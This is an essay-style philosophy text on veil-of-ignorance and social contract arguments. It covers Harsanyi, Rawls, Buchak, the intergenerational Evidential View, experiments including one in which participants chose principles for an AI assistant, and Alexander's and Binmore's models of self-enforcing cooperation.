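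The revised theorem allows for a concern with fairness without requiring it. Grant and colleagues describe an observer who hardly minds risk herself but is considering a population whose members dread it. To spare them the worry, she might prefer a society in which everyone's outcome is fixed at birth. She would then prefer accidents of birth to life chances, and some of her φ functions would not be concave.

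Harsanyi's stronger axiom also has something in its favor. The observer who uses square roots values a toss at 0.71 and giving the kidney to Ann at 0.5, so she tosses, and the coin comes up for Ann. She now has the same two options, and if she values them as before, she should toss again. She would keep tossing and never hand over the kidney. To stop, she has to give weight to the fact that Ben has already had his chance, as Broome proposed, or bind herself beforehand to accept the first result. Broome could give weight to Ben's chance without changing Harsanyi's axioms, and binding herself raises the familiar problem of keeping to a policy ex post. Harsanyi's observer has neither difficulty, because she never preferred the toss for its own sake.

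### A theorem without an observer

The 1955 paper also contains a separate result, usually called the aggregation theorem, in which nobody imagines being anyone else. It assumes that each person's good and the overall good both obey the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Making the weights equal takes a further assumption of impartiality. Diamond originally aimed his objection at this theorem, and Sen's applies to it too. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) responds to Sen by starting from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk, taken as given independently of the theorem. It proves that anyone who meets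 the theorem's conditions must rank societies by a weighted version of the same sum. A utilitarian who doubts that there is a pre-birth standpoint may find the theorem more attractive than the impartial observer, but it can't support an argument about what people would have chosen from that standpoint.

### Why choose as the observer does?

In the example of the gift from rich to poor, the observer wants the rich to give. This supports the third of the six steps, that the policy chosen before birth is impartial. Harsanyi's argument also covers people with nothing to offer in return, whom Gauthier's bargainers could ignore.

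But the impartiality comes from the equal odds, which are a premise. Grant and colleagues state their theorem for any odds at all. If the chance of being Ann is z and the chance of being Ben is 1 − z, Harsanyi's formula becomes

V = z × U(Ann) + (1 − z) × U(Ben)

Gauthier's Ann knows perfectly well who she is, so for her z is 1 and V is just her own utility. She obeys every axiom of expected utility. If she were told to use ½ instead, she could fairly ask why, and the axioms contain no answer. (Rawls also wants to keep his parties from favouring themselves, but he does it by denying them any odds.)

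In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) prove that, under certain assumptions, what someone would choose behind the veil follows from two ordinary tastes, her attitude to risk and her attitude to other people's incomes. This raises a further doubt about Harsanyi's and Rawls's view that reason constrains choices behind the veil in a way that it doesn't constrain ordinary tastes.

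Each distribution of income has a "selfish equivalent", the income that the chooser would consider just as good if everyone else got nothing. Behind the veil she faces a gamble over selfish equivalents, and she ranks it as she would any other gamble. The assumptions exclude people who are extremely spiteful or extremely altruistic. A wholly selfish person's selfish equivalent is her own income, so she ranks societies as she would rank lotteries over her own income. If the figures for A and B were incomes, a bold selfish person would choose B and a timid one would choose A, although both know equally little about who they will be.

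Their chooser keeps her own tastes, like Vickrey's immigrant, so the result doesn't apply directly to Harsanyi's observer, who has to adopt everyone else's tastes. But Harsanyi based that requirement on the principle of acceptance, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend as a way of respecting each person's point of view, and a selfish person has no obvious reason to adopt that principle.

A rich person could therefore follow the whole proof, agree that the observer would want the rich to give money away, and still keep theirs. Harsanyi would say that this person isn't judging from the moral point of view, which gives equal weight to everyone's interests, but the person could agree with that too and still not give.

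## Rawls's original position

The parties in John Rawls's original position don't know the probability of being any particular person, so they can't average over the people they might be. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that they would protect whoever turns out to be worst off. Harsanyi's observer is just as rational and knows just as little about who she is, yet she would accept a loss to the worst off whenever others gained enough from it.

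The parties know general facts about the world but nothing about themselves, not even what they will want from life. Rawls therefore has them compare societies by primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. Each party wants as much of these as she can get and takes no interest in how the others do. They assume everyone will keep to the principles they choose.

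Rawls thinks people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if jobs and public offices are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle. It ranks below the others, so a society may not take away people's liberties to raise the incomes of the poor.

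Suppose an equal society gives each of three people 10 units of primary goods, while a society that pays its surgeons and engineers more gives them 30, 15 and 12. The difference principle favours the unequal society because its poorest member has 12 units rather than 10. It would rule out a society that gave them 60, 20 and 8.

The principles apply only to the basic structure, Rawls's term for the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. A society that followed them might tax the rich to support the poor, but they don't require a rich person to give money to a poor one.

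### Choosing without odds

Harsanyi's equal odds come from the principle of insufficient reason, which lets us treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to think one more probable than another. Rawls tells his parties to ignore any probability estimate that rests on this principle alone and not on particular facts. Gustafsson (2018) explains in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls does this because the parties shouldn't try to estimate what the veil is there to hide.

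This is a weak reason if the aim is impartiality, because equal odds don't help anyone favour herself. Rawls also argues, more persuasively, that it would be reckless to stake one's whole life, and one's descendants' lives, on odds with no evidence behind them.

Without odds, the parties can't calculate expected utility. Rawls suggests that they might instead use the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is a rule for one person choosing under uncertainty, so it differs from the difference principle, which governs how a society distributes goods among its members. But a party who follows maximin and could turn out to be anybody will judge each society by its worst-off position.

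Rawls thinks the rule makes sense when the chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee herself, and has alternatives that could lead to outcomes she could hardly accept, such as slavery. He doesn't recommend it for everyday decisions.

Rawls's argument for maximin depends heavily on the condition about gains. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, point out that under Rawls's assumptions, equal odds would very plausibly lead to the same choice as maximin, and that Rawls acknowledges this. Take societies A (10 units each) and B (30, 12 and 3) again, and suppose nobody cares about having more than 10. A chooser with equal odds then counts B as 10, 10 and 3, which averages about 7.7, so she prefers A.

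So if people care that little about gains above the minimum, the parties don't need to give up probabilities. If people care more, the parties lose something by ignoring those gains. It is hard to see how the parties could know which is true of them, since they don't know what they will want from life, and one of them may turn out to have an ambition that takes a lot of money.

### Harsanyi's reply

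Harsanyi answered Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York who is offered a very good one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so under the maximin rule she should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi adds that anyone who followed the rule consistently could hardly cross a street.

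He thinks that choosing by maximin behind the veil amounts to acting as if one were nearly certain to be the worst-off person in society. Rawls rejects equal odds as groundless, but the parties have no evidence for these much stranger odds either.

Harsanyi also objects to the difference principle itself. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and will soon die even if the drug works. The cancer patient is worse off, so a rule that always puts the worst off first would give him the drug.

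Rawls agreed that maximin would be irrational as a general rule for taking risks, and he did not intend the difference principle for small-scale decisions such as how to treat hospital patients. This answers Harsanyi's examples of the flight and the antibiotic, though Harsanyi saw no reason why a basic moral principle should hold for large institutions and fail for small decisions. It doesn't explain why the parties should be so cautious about the basic structure, so Rawls still needs his claim that they have little to gain above the minimum and a great deal to lose below it.

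### A principle that is worse for everybody

Gustafsson accepts, for the sake of argument, Rawls's ban on the parties using probabilities, but argues that they would still reject the difference principle. A party can tell, without knowing who she is, that a principle is against her interests if it would give every member of society worse prospects than some alternative.

Suppose Ann and Ben can live in either a safe society or a risky one, and the odds in the risky one are known, like those of a fair coin.

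| | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails | Each can expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky society | Ann 5, Ben 1 | Ann 1, Ben 5 | 3 |
| Safe society | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 2 | 2 |

A version of the difference principle that looks at people's situations ex post, after the toss, chooses the safe society, because somebody in the risky one always ends up with 1. But both Ann and Ben have better prospects in the risky one. (Rawls bars the parties from guessing who they are. On Gustafsson's reading he lets them use odds that rest on facts, because otherwise they couldn't judge how a principle deals with risk.)

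Rawls can avoid this result because he usually states the principle in terms of the *expectations* of the least advantaged. The worst ex ante expectation is 3 in the risky society and 2 in the safe one, so the risky society is better under the principle.

The problem returns when a society can revise its institutions. Suppose the safe society now gives Ann and Ben 4 each, while the risky one gives one of them 9 and the other 1, so each expects 5. Under the difference principle, they choose the risky society. After the toss, they can switch to a third arrangement that gives each of them 3. One of them now expects only 1, so under the same principle they switch, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 4. If they foresee the switch, they will choose the safe society and get 4, which is still less than the 5 each could have expected from choosing the risky society and keeping to it.

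This is the problem Ann had with Omega, except that here the principle of justice counts against keeping to the plan. The parties could try her solution and bind their society to whichever plan was best at some particular time. But Gustafsson finds no suitable time. Societies have no exact moment of foundation, and generations overlap. Rawls also requires that people reach the same principles whenever they take up the original position, so the parties can't know what time it is.

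The argument doesn't require the parties to be indifferent to risk. Gustafsson shows that suitable numbers produce the same result unless the parties are extremely cautious. The argument also doesn't require average utility to be the right alternative, since Rawls's principle with an exception for this case would be better for everyone.

A follower of Rawls might reply that the person left with 1 has a fair complaint, whatever the odds were before the toss, and that may well be true. But the parties are supposed to arrive at principles of justice by looking after themselves, and as long as they judge this principle by their own prospects, they have a reason to choose a different one.

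### How much caution is reasonable

Many other rules for choosing fall between Harsanyi's average and Rawls's minimum. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends one in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). She thinks a rational person may give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out, rather than considering only its average value.

For three equally likely outcomes, from the worst (x₁) to the best (x₃), her formula comes to

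x₁ + r(2/3) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(1/3) × (x₃ − x₂)

The chooser starts with the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that. She then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of getting it. If r(p) is p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) is p², a one-in-three chance of an improvement adds only a ninth of its value, so she is cautious. In the table, the units are welfare, and each chooser has an equal chance of being any of the three people.

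| Society | Welfare of the three members | Average | Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² | Worst position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30, 12, 3 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 30, 12, 6 | 16 | 10.7 | 6 |

A chooser who goes by the average prefers both B and C to A, while one who looks only at the worst position prefers A to both. The cautious chooser takes A over B, but she would accept B's inequality if its worst-off person had 6 instead of 3.

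Buchak's chooser is cautious even though she values every unit of welfare equally, unlike the cautious observer that Harsanyi's theorem allows. Her caution violates Harsanyi's independence axiom, which says that mixing the same chance of something else into two prospects should not change which one is preferred.

A party in the original position has to decide how cautious to be. According to Gustafsson and Mogensen, Buchak holds that the parties should have the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. On this view, someone who chooses for people whose attitudes she doesn't know shouldn't expose them to a risk they could reasonably refuse. Many people would treat a friend's savings this way. But a party in the original position is supposed to be choosing for herself, and if she might turn out to enjoy risk, it isn't obvious why she should choose as if she were the most cautious person she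 could turn out to be.

Critics also point out that this formula can lead an agent to choose badly when she makes several choices in a row. Gustafsson (2019), in *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, argues more generally that anyone who departs from expected utility can fall into a "money pump", a series of choices that leaves her paying for something she could have had for free. An agent who can bind herself to a plan may be able to avoid this, so the argument probably counts most against agents who can't.

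None of these choosers has made an obvious mistake in reasoning. They have the same facts and are equally ignorant of who they are, but they would set up different societies. If the argument from self-modification depends on every rational agent choosing the same policy before birth, it also requires a standard for how cautious a rational agent must be, and decision theorists disagree about that.

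### Why anyone goes behind the veil

A real person who knows that she is rich can still ask why the parties' choice should matter to her. On this question, Rawls's theory differs most from the argument about a choice before birth. In that argument, the agent herself is supposed to be ignorant, and self-interest is supposed to lead her to the fair policy. Rawls does not claim this, and in his theory anyone can take up the original position at any time by reasoning as if she lacked certain information.

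Rawls uses the veil of ignorance to express the view that, in fairness, nobody should be able to shape the principles of justice to suit their own luck in birth and talent. The parties in the model are self-interested, but the person who uses the model does so because she wants to be fair. Self-interest alone would hardly lead a rich person to set aside her knowledge that she is rich. Gustafsson and Mogensen quote Rawls as saying, “We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution.”

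So Rawls doesn't have to assume that Ann existed before her conception or that she could have been Ben. But he also can't use the veil to give a selfish person a reason to be fair, and he doesn't try to.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2014, thinks the veil fails even at the more modest task. He says people who didn't know obvious facts about themselves would choose differently, but that this gives them no reason to prefer those choices to their informed ones. He grants some moral force to agreements people actually made, but none to those they would have made in ignorance.

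A defender of the veil could answer that it removes only facts that ought not to influence a choice about justice. Caplan replies that we then have to know which facts those are before we can use the veil. He doubts that any veil will make an egalitarian, who objects to inequality, agree with a libertarian, who objects to forced equality. If the egalitarian hides everyone's talents and property, the libertarian will protest that people are entitled to what they make with their talents. The veil does rule out slavery, but Caplan points out that nearly every moral theory does too.

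Caplan is right that the veil needs a moral premise, but it may still be useful to someone who accepts that premise. A judge who agrees that she should ignore a defendant's race can still be unsure how to sentence him, and imagining that she doesn't know his race may help her. Similarly, people who agree that nobody deserves their place in the social order may learn something by asking what they would choose if they didn't know their own place.

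Rawls answers the charge of circularity with his method of reflective equilibrium. We start with moral judgments we are fairly sure of, such as that slavery and religious persecution are unjust, and with a description of the original position that seems fair. Neither has to come first, so if the parties would choose a principle that conflicts with our judgments, we can revise either the description or the judgments, going back and forth until they fit. According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, Rawls rejected utilitarianism because its practical consequences conflicted with his moral intuitions.

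This makes the veil one part of a larger set of beliefs that support each other, which is a reasonable way to think about ethics. But people who start with different judgments may reach different equilibria. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* adds that our moral intuitions come partly from imagining ourselves in other people's positions, so the same cognitive biases affect both those intuitions and our choices behind the veil. A timid person's intuitions may then agree with her imagined choice because her timidity shaped both.

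### Choosing for the good news

The parties don't know which generation they belong to, which causes a problem when their choice affects who will be born. Gustafsson and Mogensen begin by asking who the parties could be. If they are everyone who will ever live, some of them could vote for a principle under which they never exist, which makes no sense. If they also include people who might have existed but never will, then people whom the principles won't govern get a say. The parties would then also have to compare existing with never existing, which may be meaningless.

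Rawls's own solution is to have all the parties belong to a single generation without knowing which one. But then each party does best if her generation saves nothing, because she can't change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls and the philosopher Jane English therefore required the parties to choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed too. Gustafsson and Mogensen find this ad hoc and think it fails for the first generation.

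Suppose the first generation can either save, so that a second generation exists and lives much better than the first, or save nothing and have no descendants. The parties believe that their choice will determine which happens, so they can reason that if they choose not to save, the second generation will never exist. Their own existence can't depend on what they decide now, so they conclude that they must belong to the first generation, even though the veil was supposed to hide this from them. They then choose to save nothing and leave no descendants.

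Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution is the Evidential View, on which the parties treat their agreement to a principle only as evidence about which principle governs their society, and not as bringing anything about. The parties also follow evidential decision theory, so they choose whatever would be the best news. If they agree to save, they learn that their society probably saves and that they may well be in the richer second generation. This is better news than learning that they are in the first generation and there will be no other.

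The same idea applies to parties who know that they belong to the same generation. They assume that everyone, past and future, complies with the principles they choose. Choosing to save is therefore evidence that their ancestors saved too, which even a purely selfish party will be glad to learn. Ann had a similar reason to give when Ben thought as she did. A party who followed causal decision theory wouldn't care which principle she chose, because on this view her choice has no effects.

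This ingenious repair makes the contract between generations coherent. But the parties' decision to save is evidence that earlier generations saved only because Rawls assumes, in the original position, that everyone always complies with the principles the parties choose. Outside the thought experiment, a woman who decides to save for her grandchildren learns almost nothing from that decision about whether her great-grandparents saved for her. The paper helps people who already accept the contract extend it to later generations, but it doesn't show that saving is in anyone's interest.

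The parties still have to choose a principle, and Gustafsson and Mogensen assume that they maximize expected utility. Rawls didn't apply maximin to saving, because the first generation is the worst off and under maximin it would save nothing. For example, a first generation might get 5 and have no descendants if it doesn't save. If it saves, it would get only 1, but a fair coin would decide whether there is a second generation of the same size, which would get 13. The value of saving depends on how the parties estimate their chances of being in each generation.

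| How the parties assign the odds | Saving | Not saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either generation is equally likely, each judged as if it will exist | (1 + 13) / 2 = 7 | 5 |
| Each of the three possible positions is equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 = 5 | 5 |
| The coin comes first, then equal odds within whatever population results | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 | 5 |

The last two rows correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether someone wakes up once or twice, and when she wakes she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

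The method in the first row gives equal weight to a generation that is sure to exist and one that has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing. It can also leave people worse off for certain. Suppose the first generation can go left or right. If it goes left, it gets 2 on heads or 10 on tails, and has no descendants. If it goes right, it gets 11 on tails, and on heads it has to choose between getting 3 with no descendants and getting 7 with a second generation that gets 1.

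Under the method, if the first generation went right and the coin landed heads, it would choose to have the second generation, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is more than the 3 it would get without descendants. Before the coin is tossed, going right is therefore worth 5, the average of the 9 that the first generation expects and the 1 that the second would get. Going left is worth 6, so the first generation goes left. But by going right and having no descendants, it could have had 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10, a gain of 1 whichever way the coin lands. The second method fails in a similar case.

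The third passes this test. It leads to what Gustafsson and Mogensen call ex post average utilitarianism, the view that we should choose whatever gives the highest expected average well-being among the people who actually exist. This is close to Harsanyi's conclusion, though the parties reach it through assumptions about evidence that he didn't need.

The principle also has an odd consequence. Suppose one option gives the first generation 6 and the second 2. The other is a coin toss that gives the first generation 9 and no descendants, or gives both generations 1. The principle favors the coin toss, because its expected average is 5 instead of 4. Yet the first generation expects 5 instead of 6, and the second, if it exists, gets 1 instead of 2. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the parties needn't mind, since choosing the coin toss makes it more likely that they are in the first generation.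 Another paper from the same project, by Gustafsson and Dean Spears, is titled *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*.

One older objection to averaging over everyone who ever lives is that it can make whether to have a child today depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Gustafsson and Mogensen say that the parties, who care only about their own lives, will ignore such objections, but admit that the objections may count against the whole idea of settling justice by such a contract.

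### What people choose in experiments

Several researchers have put real people behind something like a veil of ignorance. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a rule for distributing income. The groups could choose to maximize the lowest income (Rawls's rule), maximize the average (Harsanyi's), or maximize the average subject to either a guaranteed floor or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. After the discussion, the experimenters randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them accordingly.

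Most groups chose to raise the average as long as no one fell below a floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes such rules as hybrids of a welfare floor and maximization. They seem to appeal to people who want to avoid disaster but also care about getting more than the minimum. Rawls's condition that people care little about such gains already looked doubtful. People who agree on a floor must still decide how high it should be.

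Later experiments tested whether the veil changes people's minds about particular dilemmas. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them five chances in six of living, and not pushing only one in six. When they then judged the ordinary version, they morally approved of pushing more often than participants who had not done the exercise.

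Huang and colleagues found the same kind of shift in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes the donation experiment, in which participants chose whether $200 would go to an American or an Indian charity for the blind. Those behind the veil imagined a one-in-three chance of being an American whom the money would help and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian, and they chose the Indian charity more often than other participants did. Reasoning about probabilities didn't explain the effect by itself. In the car experiment, some participants imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the one passenger rather than one of the nine pedestrians. They were less inclined afterwards to save the pedestrians than participants who imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people.

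Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take their findings as further support for judging actions by their consequences. But they told participants to assume equal odds, which Rawls forbids. The footbridge case also can't distinguish his view from Harsanyi's. Somebody dies under either option, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin ranks the options equally. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would protect the worst off when doing so disadvantages others.

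Weidinger and colleagues tested that choice more directly. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant was in a group of four, had their own field of trees to harvest, and earned more for a bigger harvest. Some fields had far more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. It could help the players with the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Participants in one condition chose behind a veil, before learning which field was theirs, while the others already knew.

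In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. In the two largest, with about 890 people each, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil. If half of those who knew their field had chosen it, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% chose it behind the veil. So the veil changed many people's choices, but people behind it didn't all choose the same principle.

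The effect also depended on how Weidinger and colleagues presented the choice. In the fifth study, they found no reliable difference between the groups when they called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. A perfectly rational chooser who understood the charts should care only about the results, so the wording presumably caused part of the effect.

Whether people behind a veil are protecting themselves or trying to be fair matters for the whole argument. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard statistical measure. Their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%, and their politics for even less. This comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because people wrote their explanations after choosing and may have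 been justifying their choices, whereas the questions about risk were general. But Weidinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that self-protection can't explain.

This mostly suits Rawls's purpose, since he wanted the veil to help people who already care about fairness. It is less helpful to anyone who hopes to derive fairness from self-interest, because many of these participants seem to have valued fairness before they went behind the veil. Even when Weidinger and colleagues told participants that the other players were computer bots, some still explained their choice by saying it was fair.

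## Keeping the agreement once one knows who one is

Someone who already values fairness has a reason to do what she would have agreed to behind a veil. A king who cares only about himself needs a different reason. Suppose he takes 3 units of utility from each of his 99 subjects and gains 100 for himself. A chooser with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people expects

(100 − 99 × 3) / 100 = −1.97

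from this arrangement, so she forbids it. But the king knows he is the king, and to him the ban is worth −100.

This is the compliance problem, and every theory that relies on imaginary choosers faces some form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* distinguishes the choosers in the model from the real people who are to live by the contract, and points out that the real people must in some way share the choosers' reasoning. Rawls's readers can share it because they want to be fair, and Gauthier's bargainers share it because they are the choosers, but it is hard to see how a selfish king could.

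### A hundred men ranked by strength

In *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, a September 2014 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander says that there is no veil, and that the king knows he is king and would like to go on oppressing people. He then asks how far selfish people could get without a veil.

He imagines a hundred men, Person 1 to Person 100, who meet in random pairs. The man with the higher number is stronger and can always oppress the weaker one at no risk to himself. A god enforces every oath but does not otherwise intervene, so nobody has to worry that others will break their word.

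Person n is the stronger man in about n encounters out of 100. If an act of oppression brings the oppressor 1 unit and costs the victim L, then over 100 encounters he gains n and loses (100 − n) × L. He is better off with a ban on that act when

L > n / (100 − n)

Person 50 wants to ban any act that costs the victim more than it brings the oppressor, which is where a utilitarian would draw the line. Person 99 wants a ban only if the harm is more than 99 times the gain, as when someone breaks another man's ribs to feel slightly better after a bad day. Person 100 is never the victim, so he wants no bans at all. (The toddlers' pact followed the same rule.)

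This suggests a hierarchy of agreements, in which weaker men sign strict bans and stronger men sign only lenient ones. Alexander thinks real life looks a bit like this, since a servant may spend hours polishing a floor so that a king doesn't have to see one spot. He also finds it repugnant that the weak would have to meet the highest moral standard.

But even the ladder collapses. Take the ban on breaking ribs, which 99 of the men favour. Person 100 won't sign it. Only Person 100 can hurt Person 99, so Person 99 would give up his own victims by signing and get nothing back, and he refuses too. Person 98 is then in the same position, and so on down to Person 2. Person 1 has nobody to oppress, so signing makes no difference to him. In any group of signatories, the others' promises are worth nothing to the strongest member. Making the ban conditional on everyone's signing doesn't help, because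 Person 100 still refuses.

Alexander calls this a stupid result and compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma that two people play exactly 100 times. Neither player can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. Since they know this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. He suspects there is a superrational solution, in which agents who reason alike all decide to cooperate, but he doesn't have one. It would have to account for Person 100 being in a different position from everyone else.

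One of his commenters replied that most people would never work through the induction, and that those who could would know that the others hadn't. This may well explain why real societies don't collapse in this way. If so, these people cooperate because they are not perfect reasoners, which is a problem for the view that greater intelligence would make agents converge on moral behaviour.

The men could do better if they were allowed to pay each other. Suppose Person 100 would gain 1 by breaking Person 99's ribs, and Person 99 would lose 100. Person 99 can offer him 2 not to do it, and the god will hold them both to the deal. As when the Nerds bought off the Jocks, the weak end up paying the strong not to hurt them.

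### When the strongest man can lose

Alexander suggests some variations without working them out. In the first, strength only affects the odds, and a man's chance of winning is his own strength divided by the sum of both men's strengths. Person 100 then beats Person 50 two times in three, and his odds against Person 99 are close to even. Over all 99 opponents, he wins on average

(100/101 + 100/102 + … + 100/199) / 99 ≈ 0.69

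of his encounters. He therefore favours banning any act whose harm is more than 0.69 / 0.31, or about 2.25, times the gain.

| | The stronger man always wins: share won | Wants a ban when harm ÷ gain exceeds | Strength sets the odds: share won | Wants a ban when harm ÷ gain exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 25 | 25% | 0.33 | 40% | 0.66 |
| Person 50 | 50% | 1 | 55% | 1.20 |
| Person 75 | 75% | 3 | 63% | 1.73 |
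| Person 99 | 99% | 99 | 69% | 2.23 |
| Person 100 | 100% | never | 69% | 2.25 |

Suppose an act costs the victim three times what the oppressor gains, and a ban takes effect only if all hundred men sign. Per encounter, Person 100 gives up 0.69 and saves 0.31 × 3 ≈ 0.92, so he gains 0.23. Everyone weaker gains more, so they all sign and the unravelling never starts. The requirement that everyone sign matters because if each man's signature bound him whatever the others did, each would want the others to sign but would refuse to sign himself, as in the gift game between Ann and Ben.

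Everyone who signs the agreement knows who he is. Person 100 knows exactly how strong he is, and signs because he doesn't know whether he will win his next fight. This real uncertainty gives him a selfish reason to sign, which he would not get from pretending not to know who he is behind a veil of ignorance.

It doesn't make him impartial, though. A chooser who might be any of the hundred would ban every act that did more harm than good. If the harm is only twice the gain, the thirteen strongest men refuse that ban. The other 87 could try a ban that covers only themselves, but Person 87 would then be the strongest. He would win about 69% of his fights with the rest, so he would refuse too, and the agreement would unravel again. Even when the harm is three times the gain, Person 100 would prefer a ban that left out Persons 1 to 33, because he beats each of them at least three times in four.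 This weakest third get protection only if the strong can't choose whom to include.

In another of Alexander's variations, men can form gangs. Kings may behave better because their subjects could overthrow them, and he thinks some countries introduced welfare partly to make the poor less likely to revolt. But the strong can form gangs too. He doubts that anyone could calculate the result, and wonders whether that unpredictability might make people more willing to accept rules.

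### Keeping the policy, or refusing the veil

A king who is already safe from his subjects has no such uncertainty. On the updateless view, he should still follow the policy that would have looked best before he knew who he was. If he would have wanted kings to show restraint, he should show it even without a god to compel him.

He can answer that he sees no reason to step behind the veil. The same dispute arises over how much people alive today should leave for later generations. Someone who didn't know when she would be born wouldn't let the earliest generations take everything. But a selfish person who knows she was born early can ask why she should reason as if she didn't know.

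The updateless reason to help someone is that, had things gone differently, they would have been deciding whether to help you, using similar reasoning. People in the distant future may not reason similarly, especially if they have altered their own minds, and it may always have been very unlikely that anyone like you would be born among them. Either would weaken the symmetry between you and them, and with it your reason to help. The same applies to the king and his subjects.

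A defender can reply that the king can reason this way without giving up his loyalties. He can care only about himself and his children and still pick a policy by asking how it would serve them in every position they might have occupied. This makes the updateless view easier to accept, but it also makes his policy less likely to be impartial.

The selfish person can also argue for waiting. If there is a good reason to share with later generations, she can recognize it later, perhaps with the help of a much more intelligent adviser, and act on it then, so she need not commit herself today. This is a fair answer to an updateless theorist, who thinks the reason still holds after she learns the facts. But if the reason holds only until she learns them, waiting amounts to refusing.

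### Agreements that enforce themselves

Alexander's god holds people to the deal they would have made behind the veil. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) complains that moral philosophers keep inventing something to do this. Harsanyi relied on "moral commitment" and Rawls on "natural duty". Binmore thinks we aren't entitled to invent anything. Police and judges don't solve the problem either, because they have interests of their own.

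In his view, an agreement lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by keeping it as long as the others do. His example is sharing food. Vampire bats die if they go several nights without feeding, and those that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, especially ones that have helped them before. Two human foragers, Adam and Eve, could insure each other in the same way.

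Some invented numbers show how this can hold without a contract. Suppose exactly one of them finds food each day, with equal chances. A whole catch is worth 10 units of utility to whoever eats it, half a catch is worth 8, and going hungry is worth 0. If they share, each gets 8 every day, and if they don't, each gets 5 on average. On a day when Eve is lucky, she could keep everything and gain 2, but if Adam then never shares with her again, she loses 3 on each later day. If δ is the chance on any day that they will still be together the next, she should share when

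3 × δ / (1 − δ) > 2

which means whenever δ is above 40%.

This is an instance of the folk theorem in game theory. If people expect to keep dealing with each other, care enough about the future and can see what the others do, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the least the others could force on them. The players must not know which round will be the last, which is why cooperation failed in the game of exactly 100 rounds.

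Now suppose Eve discovers that she will be lucky every day. Sharing would leave her 2 a day worse off from then on, and Adam has nothing to threaten her with, so she stops. She and Adam had kept their agreement because each morning they were again uncertain about their luck. Eve is now like the king, whose uncertainty doesn't return once he is born. The threat of punishment that the folk theorem relies on can't restrain Person 100 in the original model either, because the others can't hold him below what he takes by force.

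Binmore suspects that people's sense of fairness grew out of such insurance. Someone who can imagine being unlucky tomorrow can also imagine being Eve, though he stresses that being Eve is only pretence. In his theory, people use this pretence to choose among the many arrangements that would hold anyway. Sugden, in comments published with the lecture, doubts that people do even this. Drivers at a crossroads let whoever arrived first go first because they expect everyone else to, without needing to imagine a bargain. Binmore replied that Rawls and Harsanyi had still noticed something real about how fairness works. Whether Binmore or Sugden is right, the king has a reason to comply only if complying benefits him.

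Binmore also argues that bargaining behind the veil leads to a utilitarian result if there is an outside enforcer and an egalitarian result if there isn't. Ann and Ben's choice between a safe and a risky society shows roughly why. If an enforcer will hold them to their agreement, they can choose the risky society, which offers both of them better prospects. Otherwise, whoever does badly can demand a new agreement, so they do better to choose the safe society.

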